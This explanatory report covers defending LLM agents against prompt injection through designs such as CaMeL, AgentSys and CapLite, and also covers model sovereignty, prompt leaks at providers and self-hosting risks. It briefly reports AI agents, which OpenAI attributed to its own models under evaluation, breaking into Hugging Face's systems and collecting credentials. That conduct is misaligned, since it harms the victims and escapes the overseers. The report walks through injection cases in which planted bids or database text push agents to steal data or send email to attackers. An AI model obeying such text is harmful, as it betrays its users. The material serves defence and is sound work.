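Even if attackers never adapted to the filter on the supplier inbox, it would let through about one hostile message a year, and the model might obey that message. A company can prepare by assuming that an attacker controls the model and working out what the software around it would still prevent. David C describes the worst case of an injection as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He advises designers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code, which limit the agent's actions no matter how persuasive the planted text is.

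### Two rules for permissions

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A bracket supplier can't search the manufacturer's contracts, so an agent that has opened the supplier's bid shouldn't be able to search them either.

Taken literally, this rule prevents one model from reading two suppliers' bids together, even though comparing bids is the agent's main job. An agent with both bids in its context window should have only the permissions that both suppliers share, and neither supplier may see the other's bid. A company that wants to follow the rule has to divide the work among several models or sessions.

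Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions that send no data out.

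The purchasing agent has all three properties, and it would still have them if the company took away its access to contracts and rival bids. A hostile bid could still make it order 5,000 unneeded brackets, so the company should count the ordering system as a sensitive system.

Meta's rule lets an agent change its permissions during a session if the change is one-way. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its outbound access before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session with an empty context window also separates two stages of work, provided that nothing else, such as long-term memory, carries text between them. Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give a misleading answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

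### Deciding what to do before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents on this principle and argues for them using ten case studies rather than benchmark scores.

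| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
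| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the action chosen before the removal, if it is in the prompt |

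Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the body of the email. The protection also depends on how much the tools can do. An assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

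Map-reduce gives tighter control when the agent can handle each document separately. For example, an agent may have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reports only whether each file is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly included, but its author could have done the same by writing a convincing invoice.

### A planner that never sees the bids

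Willison (2023) proposed the dual-LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In the purchasing agent, a privileged model would receive the buyer's request and have access to the tools but never read the bids. A quarantined model with no tools would read them instead. The harness would store each value the quarantined model extracted under a name such as *$bid-1-price*, and the privileged model would see only the name. When it used that name in a tool call, the harness would substitute the value.

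Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model extract a different address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Applied to a buyer's request to ask the cheapest bracket supplier for a delivery date, the steps would be:

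1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the bids, extracts a price and a reply address from each, finds the lowest price and sends an email.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from a bid, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and requires a particular type of answer, such as a number or an email address.
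3. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The reply address came from a bid, so the interpreter treats it, and anything derived from it, as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow email only to registered suppliers and require the buyer's approval for any other address.

The paragraph asking for rivals' contracts can't add a contract search to the program, because the program existed before any model read the bid. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside data can affect which planned branch runs, and so, for example, which supplier gets the email, but it can't create a new branch.

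CaMeL does not check whether a permitted value is true. If a bid gives a false delivery time and the program copies it into a report, the report will be wrong. CaMeL's developers write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". They also note that someone must write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

The design also helps privacy because the privileged model never needs access to the bids. A company could use an inference provider for that model and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

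### Keeping outside text out of working memory

A fixed program makes it hard for an agent to change course when it finds something unexpected. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent choose each step as it goes but keeps raw outside text out of its context window. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second round and 5.9% in the third. Text that arrives early stays in the context window, so it can influence every later decision.

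In AgentSys, the main agent declares which fields it needs, such as a supplier's name and price, before it calls a tool. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output, fills in the fields and returns them. If the worker tries to call a tool that could change something, a checking model decides whether the call fits the user's request. The checking model receives the request and a list of the calls so far, but none of the raw output. If it rejects the call, another model deletes anything in the output that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a set limit.

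With GPT-4o-mini as the model, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.8% of attacked tasks, and completion of ordinary tasks rose from 63.5% to 64.4%. Isolation without the checking and deleting reduced attack success to 2.2% but lowered completion of ordinary tasks to 56.1%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

AgentSys provides a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. Wen and colleagues describe the returned fields as validated, but the main agent checks only that the answer is valid JSON, a common data format. A planted instruction can therefore get the worker to add an extra field, or can remain inside a permitted one such as a name. When the researchers wrote an attack that requested an extra field, the attack success rate rose to 1.4%. With an automated search that revised failed attacks, it reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. Those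 rates are low, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a larger search would raise them.

### What the protection costs

Two studies have run several of these designs on AgentDojo with a fixed attack. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. In Progent, DRIFT and IPIGuard, the agent's own model writes a policy or plan that the system then enforces. CapLite uses fixed rules instead. The table shows ordinary task completion and the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded. A dash means the study did not test that design.

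| Design | Completion, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Completion, 15 open models | Attack success, 15 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 59.4% | 16.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| CapLite | – | – | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | – | – |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| IPIGuard | – | – | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 43.8% | 4.9% |

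Neither study is neutral, since each team developed one of the defences it tested. But both found that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks and more than halves the number of tasks completed. Xu and colleagues also measured about 94,000 tokens per task for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

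Part of the loss comes from models that can't write a working program. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce one in 68% of runs. Google's Gemma-4-12B failed in only about 3%, and with CaMeL it completed 55.5% of attacked tasks, compared with 63.4% without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested systems of several agents, also found a modest loss for the strongest models they tested.

Better models may not entirely remove the loss in task performance. In the Amazon study of attacks without commands, agents using CaMeL failed most of their ordinary tasks. Many of those tasks required the agent to check a record before deciding what to do, which is probably harder to express in a program written beforehand.

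The designs that let agents complete more ordinary tasks also let more attacks through, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the policies that the agent's model writes. Progent's policies were both too loose and too strict. Across the 15 models, 676 attacks got past them, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by about 16 percentage points. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success with Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and their policies didn't offset this.

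CapLite does not let the model write the policy. A planner sees only the user's request and commits to every action that will change something. Code then blocks an action unless the request states the recipient, amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add actions after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, which is good evidence for settling the plan before tool results are read.

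CapLite doesn't restrict the body of a message or the agent's final answer, so its guarantee doesn't stop a false statement from reaching the user. If a buyer asks the agent to email "the cheapest supplier", the agent has to ask for confirmation because the request doesn't name the supplier.

### Protected agents can hijack one another

Protecting each agent with CaMeL may still leave a company's system unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, built a system of three CaMeL-protected agents, in which an orchestrator passed tasks to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

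The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data and followed their existing plans. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted input from its user. The notification agent planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the attacker.

The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies to test only whether the plans stayed intact. The attacker's address looked like part of a trusted request by the time it reached the notification agent, so checking labels there would not have revealed the problem. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email.

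The proposed solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that data keeps its label. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Ordinary benchmark attacks therefore seem to exploit the flaw only rarely, but someone who knows how the agents are connected could target it.

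### Limits in the surrounding systems

A company can restrict an existing agent without rebuilding it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for its customers, recommends giving an agent short-lived credentials for a specific task. For the bracket comparison, the contract store could issue a credential that lets the agent read bracket contracts for one hour and do nothing else. A hijacked agent could still misuse those contracts, but it couldn't read the rest. The contract store should enforce the limit itself, since the attacker may control the agent.

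Limits on amounts and recipients don't fully define a task. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the price are both within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a new contract, so the renewal should need separate approval.

An outbound allow-list lets the agent send data only to approved destinations. An approved web service may still pass data on elsewhere, as in the Copilot attacks. Exact entries, such as suppliers' registered email addresses, are therefore safer than whole services. The list also has to cover every route by which the agent can send data. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass the controls on its other tools.

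A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. In a case study of an agent that analyses databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox would not make the agent less useful. The sandbox would keep harmful code away from the company's working systems, but private data could still leak through the analysis or charts the agent returns.

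Human reviewers can catch unsafe actions that fixed rules can't detect, but they become unreliable when they get too many requests. If each of the purchasing agent's 400 weekly messages led to three tool calls and every call needed approval, the buyer would make 240 decisions per working day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display.

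It helps to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. Even if a reviewer must approve an email before it goes out, private data the agent has already read might still leave by another route.

Logs can help a company find an attack that its other measures missed. David C suggests recording tool calls and possibly everything the model reads and writes. Failed tool calls are worth checking because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection. OpenAI prefers to keep sensitive content in logs to a minimum because logs can leak. The manufacturer could record which messages were in the context window at each tool call, without copying their text. An investigator could then see that the agent emailed rivals' contracts just after opening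 one supplier's bid.

### The purchasing agent, rebuilt

The manufacturer can combine these ideas because its comparisons follow much the same steps every week. A separate quarantined model reads each bid, as in map-reduce, and can return only numbers. Ordinary code ranks the results, and the buyer approves the order.

| Part of the agent | Old permission | New permission | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
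| Bids | One model reads them all and has every tool | A model without tools reads one bid and returns its price, quantity and delivery time | Noticing unusual offers |
| Contracts | Searches the full text | Looks up prices and expiry dates that staff have entered | Answering questions about clauses |
| Email | Sends any text to any address | Code sends a standard request for missing figures to the supplier's registered address | Negotiating and answering questions |
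| Purchase orders | Files small orders with notes | Prepares an order without notes for the buyer to approve | Ordering unattended |

The hijacked bid now reaches a model that can't search for contracts, has no other bids in its context window and can return only three numbers. A bid that misstates the company's purchasing policy fails too, because the form has no field for policy. The supplier can still get the model to record a lower price than the bid offers, so the approval screen shows the winning bid next to the extracted figures. The quantity comes from the buyer's request, so no bid can turn an order for 500 brackets into one for 5,000.

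The old agent had 14 paths to harm, eight of which led to data theft. Those eight are now closed because no outbound channel can carry private data. Contract clauses also no longer reach a model, so bids are the only entry route left. Two of the other six paths remain. A bid can skew the recommendation, or it can lead to a bad order that the buyer approves by mistake.

If the agent prepares 30 orders a week, the buyer has six to approve each working day, few enough to check properly. The buyer also has to write any unusual emails and look for offers that don't fit the form, such as a discount for ordering two products together. For questions about contract clauses, the company could add a separate agent that reads the full contracts but can't send anything or file orders. That would add one more path for injection, since a planted clause could skew the agent's answers.

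### Do the limits leave enough useful work?

Companies buy agents to handle work nobody has planned in advance, which is an obvious objection to these designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents would still be worth having. In most cases, they expect a fixed plan to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes.

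The benchmark results support the objection for broad assistants. CaMeL and CapLite finished fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as undefended agents in these tests, and few companies would accept that across all their office work. Meta also acknowledges that its rule doesn't fit some valuable uses well, such as background processes where waiting for a person would be disruptive. The objection is much weaker for the purchasing agent, which still reads all 400 messages and produces the comparison the buyer wants.

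By late 2026, several mainstream products had adopted some of the simpler limits. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricted outbound requests, Anthropic's Auto Mode blocked dangerous actions, and Copilot ran code in a sandbox. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether these products also separate planning from reading, as CaMeL does. Copilot evidently didn't in the summer of 2026, because the ReLeak emails could steer its actions.

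## What does model sovereignty mean, and what does it protect against?

The rebuilt purchasing agent has no outbound channel that a supplier could use to steal private data. But if the manufacturer buys inference from a provider, every bid still leaves the company when a model reads it. Taking tools away from the model limits what outsiders can do through the agent but doesn't limit the provider.

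Model sovereignty is a matter of degree. An organisation can judge how much it has by asking four questions:

- Who runs the model?
- Who can see the prompts and answers?
- Who can stop the service?
- Who can change the model or its answers?

For a company that buys inference, the answer to all four is mainly the provider. An intruder on the provider's servers could read the bids and change the model's output without planting any instructions. The limits on the rebuilt agent don't prevent the intruder from reading the bids, but they do reduce the harm from changed output. The agent's model returns only three numbers per bid, so the intruder could falsify those numbers but couldn't make the agent email anyone.

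### Residency, open weights and national AI

Data residency concerns where an organisation's data is stored and processed, not who controls the machines there. Atlas Cloud, a US company, sells access to models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. It used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid having customers' data processed in China, but this did not give it control over who could see the data. Information that customers submitted was still potentially exposed once it reached MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, which carries a Reuters report.

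Choosing an open-weight model isn't enough for sovereignty either. OpenRouter forwards prompts to one of several providers. Releasebot's *OpenRouter Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's figure that open-weight models accounted for about 70% of its paid tokens in October 2026. Other companies still ran those models and received the prompts. Customers gained some independence because they could move to another host, or to their own machines, without changing models.

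Governments use "sovereign AI" for a national goal, usually a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. A domestic provider might serve that goal but leave the manufacturer just as dependent on a provider. A European manufacturer that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers would have considerable control over its model but do little for Europe's AI industry.

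### How the European Commission scores sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), written for buying cloud services, has the most detailed official criteria. Its eight objectives cover strategy, law and jurisdiction, data and AI, operations, the supply chain, technology, security and compliance, and environmental sustainability. arc42's *EU CSF*, a summary for software architects, reduces most of this to who controls a service, which jurisdictions affect it and what outside dependencies it has.

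Assessors give each service a level from 0 to 4. The European Commission (2026) describes level 2 as data sovereignty, level 3 as technological autonomy and level 4 as full sovereignty. It also calculates an overall score from 48 criteria. The public body buying the service sets the minimum level.

These levels measure control over data separately from control over technology. A provider might protect its customers' data well and still depend on foreign software that it couldn't replace. The framework is also broader than model sovereignty because it includes a model's environmental effects, which have no bearing on who can read a prompt. Definitions from consultancies and cloud companies need more caution, because these companies may also sell the services that meet them. When they market a service as "sovereign", they could mean only that the data stays in the country.

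### From a router to a home-grown model

Six common arrangements give an organisation different amounts of control. Contracts vary, so the table shows the usual position.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can see the prompts | Who can stop the service | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | A provider that the router selects | The router, the provider and anyone they forward prompts to | The router or the provider | The router or the provider |
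| Direct provider | The provider | The provider, and any subcontractors it uses | The provider | The provider |
| Dedicated or sovereign cloud | A cloud company, on reserved machines or under local control | The cloud company's administrators, within limits set by contract | The cloud company | The customer or the model's developer, depending on the contract |
| Confidential computing | A host, inside protected hardware | Only the customer, if the protection works | The host | The host, but the customer can detect a change |
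| Self-hosted open weights | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Own training | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, which also chose the training data |

With a router, customers don't have to integrate with each provider separately. OpenRouter selects a provider for each request by current price, speed and reliability, and switches to another if the first fails. It normally keeps a conversation with one provider, but over a year the manufacturer's bids could still pass through many companies' machines.

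Since May 2026, OpenRouter customers have had separate settings for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the remaining providers, according to OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026). But these settings work only if the providers comply. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' legal terms, reads OpenRouter's policy as saying that it neither governs nor guarantees how those providers handle data.

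Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use someone else's machine without trusting its administrators. The host runs the model in an enclave, a protected part of the hardware whose memory the host can't read. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of what software it has loaded, which the customer's software can check before sending a prompt. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) is a product page for one such service, which also provides signed receipts.

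An enclave doesn't protect everything around it. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports a flaw in the interface customers use to manage their protected machines. An attacker could replace a machine's start-up script with one that copied the machine's secrets to an outside server. Phala found that the flaw had not affected the enclaves or the attestation, but neither could protect customers whose machines had run the attacker's script.

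An organisation that hosts an open-weight model itself can keep a version for as long as it likes or train it further. It still depends on the original developer's choices about training data, and usually on that developer for better models. Training a model from scratch removes that dependence, but few organisations could justify the cost for comparing bids. Self-hosting either kind of model also brings new security risks.

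### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The most direct evidence about who sees prompts comes from HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore reported three breaches of AI providers, the theft of prompts, and privacy settings that were ignored.

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets. The secrets were keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords for remote machines, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each secret went into one prompt to one provider. Moore controlled the systems the secrets led to, so if anyone tried to use one, he knew which prompt it had come from.

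The team also traced the routes its prompts took, using clues such as error messages that one company's system had passed on from another's. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, the team mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify. A customer might therefore have no practical way to list the companies that receive its prompts.

Attackers appeared to have breached at least three hosting providers. In the worst of these cases, they stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and eventually used the keys for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the attackers checked whether the keys gave access to stored files and other secrets, and tried to turn on AI models in the accounts. They also added user accounts so they could get back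 in later.

Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected the requests. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, they almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. None of the three providers knew about the breach until Dragos told them.

Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where resellers compete to sell access to models, several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging. Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and found that people later used only the secrets sent through certain resellers, so the difference lay in who had handled the requests.

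Zero data retention did not reliably prevent exposure. Systems belonging to one Chinese developer opened the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two thirds. The marked requests may have taken different routes, so the higher share doesn't mean the setting attracted attention. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

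Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax. Links had repeatedly been opened from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after the requests. Another link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and was opened on devices in Beijing and Shanghai. The links were opened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. The exposure therefore came from the operator of the machines, not from the model weights, which is good evidence that self-hosting would have prevented it.

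In the study, an opened link is weaker evidence than the use of stolen keys to add accounts, because an automatic security scan might do the first but no ordinary scan would do the second. The method can't detect someone who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone, so there may have been more leaks than Moore found. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* rightly notes that the experiment doesn't show that every provider exposes its customers' conversations.

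Software can remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave the company, because these have recognisable formats. A supplier's price for steel brackets is harder to filter out because it looks like any other number, and the model needs it to compare prices.

### What the companies said

OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and notified customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each the address where one provider serves one model, until they pass new checks. Some of those withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter is adopting Moore's method to test where providers actually send its customers' requests.

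Accounts differ on which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which both draw on BleepingComputer, name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers. All three companies named in the first two articles disclosed problems, as the table shows.

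| Company | What it disclosed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model and obtained application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

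A contract with Novita would not have protected a customer from that last mistake, which lasted more than five months. The customer might have chosen Novita specifically to keep its prompts away from MiniMax. It is unclear whether Phala's compromised server used the enclave that Phala advertises for the same DeepSeek model.

MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some to look for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations, that it had deleted the stored links and that the activity had stopped. In the requests it examined, it found no evidence that conversations had been disclosed to third parties.

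An automatic scan could plausibly explain the visits from Singapore. It explains the link in the Feishu channel less convincingly, although an employee investigating a suspicious link might have posted it there. Even if MiniMax's account is correct, the system stored part of a message after the customer had asked it not to store anything. Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of its models to treat any secrets they had submitted as potentially exposed.

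### Locked out during a break-in

Providers also decide which requests their models will answer. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, encountered these limits in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI later said its own models, which it had been evaluating, were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. The agents used that machine to collect credentials, then moved into several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted language models to help reconstruct the attack.

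Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. It also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

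This is a single case, and Hugging Face had hardware and expertise that many companies lack. A self-hosted model may also refuse, because developers train open-weight models to refuse some requests. But Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 without an outside company's filter, and could have retrained the model or tried another. The company recommends choosing and checking a self-hosted model before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

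The purchasing agent is unlikely to have this problem, since comparing bracket prices doesn't resemble hacking, but the manufacturer's security team might have it if it wanted a model's help with the logs of a hijacked agent. Those logs could contain hostile instructions and credentials, much like the material the filters blocked for Hugging Face.

### Models that disappear

A provider can retire a model, cut off a customer or suffer an outage. Providers routinely retire models. At the start of 2024, for example, OpenAI shut down GPT-3 models of the kind Goodside tricked in 2022. Customers can usually move to a newer model, but they have to test their agents again because a defence that works well with one model can fail with another, as Xu and colleagues found with CaMeL.

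A customer can also lose access because of who owns it. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes coding software, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

Anthropic's customers abruptly lost access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, when the US government forced the company to take both models completely offline. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises WIRED's reporting on a possible cause. The South Korean company SK Telecom had access to Mythos through a partner programme, and US officials worried about its alleged ties to China. The White House told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately.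 SK Telecom denied having such ties.

Amazon and other companies then reported flaws in Fable 5 that could let users get around its safety restrictions. According to WIRED, the two events together led the White House to force both models offline. Most of Anthropic's customers had no part in either event, but a company that depended on Fable 5 could still lose access to it because of another customer's alleged connections and a flaw the company had never exploited.

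Signing up with a second provider helps, but two providers can fail at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down at nearly the same time. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, reported a failure at its data centre in Memphis. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which might explain why two of Anthropic's models failed too. Nobody has shown that the outages were connected, but with such rentals, a customer could pay two competing providers and still depend on one data centre.

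If an organisation downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, nobody can withdraw them remotely. The machines can still fail, and the organisation then has to repair them.

### When a government asks for the data

Governments can order companies to hand over data. The best-known law in debates about cloud sovereignty is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If a European manufacturer bought inference from an American company's data centre in Frankfurt, US authorities could order that company to produce the manufacturer's data.

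According to heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, the European Commission's framework rates how well a service is shielded from authorities outside the EU, in direct response to the CLOUD Act and similar laws. US authorities would normally find it harder to reach a sovereign cloud run by a European company without a foreign parent than one run by the European branch of an American company.

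An order can reach only data that the provider still has or can obtain. Zero data retention therefore helps if the provider follows it, and an enclave helps if the provider can't read what is inside. The manufacturer doesn't run the servers, so it can't easily verify that the provider keeps no data.

If the manufacturer hosted the model itself, it would still have to obey valid orders from countries where it does business. But the orders would come to the manufacturer directly, so it would know about them and could challenge them in court. When an outside provider hands over a customer's data, a court can sometimes forbid the provider to tell the customer.

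It is unclear how often governments use these powers to obtain companies' prompts. The risk also depends on the data. Foreign authorities would rarely want a week's bracket prices, but they might want the correspondence of a defence contractor or a company under investigation for breaking sanctions.

### The case for a large provider

The Dragos findings mostly concern intermediaries, resellers and smaller hosts, so they are a weak reason to leave a large provider. Moore himself considers a direct contract with a first-tier provider a reasonable alternative to self-hosting. Under such a contract, fewer companies can read the prompts, and the manufacturer knows who is responsible for protecting them.

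Large providers can also afford specialist security teams that watch for intrusions around the clock, which a manufacturer with a small IT department would struggle to match. This argument is strong in principle, but no published study seems to compare how often prompts leak from large providers, small hosts and self-hosted systems.

Large providers have had failures too. In November 2025 an attacker stole data about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI's web analytics. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that no prompts, passwords or access keys were exposed, so this was much less serious than the breaches Moore found.

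In August 2026, researchers reported a flaw that came closer to exposing the contents of prompts. It affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose services return some of a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), the researchers got weaker models to reveal the blocks' contents, including passwords and access keys, and recovered thousands of private items from public logs. A customer that had kept its logs private would have been much less exposed.

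If the manufacturer uses a router, it could therefore avoid most of the leaks that Moore found by contracting directly with a large provider, without buying any hardware. The provider could still retire the model, refuse requests from the manufacturer's security team or receive an order for the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer would have to run the model itself to take those decisions away from the provider.

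## What new attack surfaces come with hosting a model?

An organisation that hosts a model to gain sovereignty takes on files from outside, software to run them, and maintenance that a provider used to do, all of which add to its attack surface. If the manufacturer hosts the purchasing agent's model, its staff have to choose a copy of the model, check it, load it into an inference server, and keep that server updated and closed to unauthorised users. An attacker can exploit a mistake at any of these steps without sending the company a bid.

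### Model files that run code

A file of model weights can carry malicious code. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding saved data, and an attacker can use them to run a program on the computer that loads the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, with nothing to execute. Most popular open-weight models are available without pickle, so the manufacturer can refuse pickle files without losing many options.

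That still leaves the rest of the model's repository, the online folder that holds its files. It may include Python code, which some new model designs need in order to run. vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, has a setting that is supposed to forbid such code. In 2026 its developers fixed three flaws that let a malicious repository run code anyway.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | When the repository's code could run | Fixed in vLLM |
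|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807 | 21 January | As the server started, because vLLM didn't check the setting | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 27 March | When the server loaded either of two model designs, even if the user had forbidden it | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | 22 June | Only if the server ran in Python's optimised mode | 0.22.0 |

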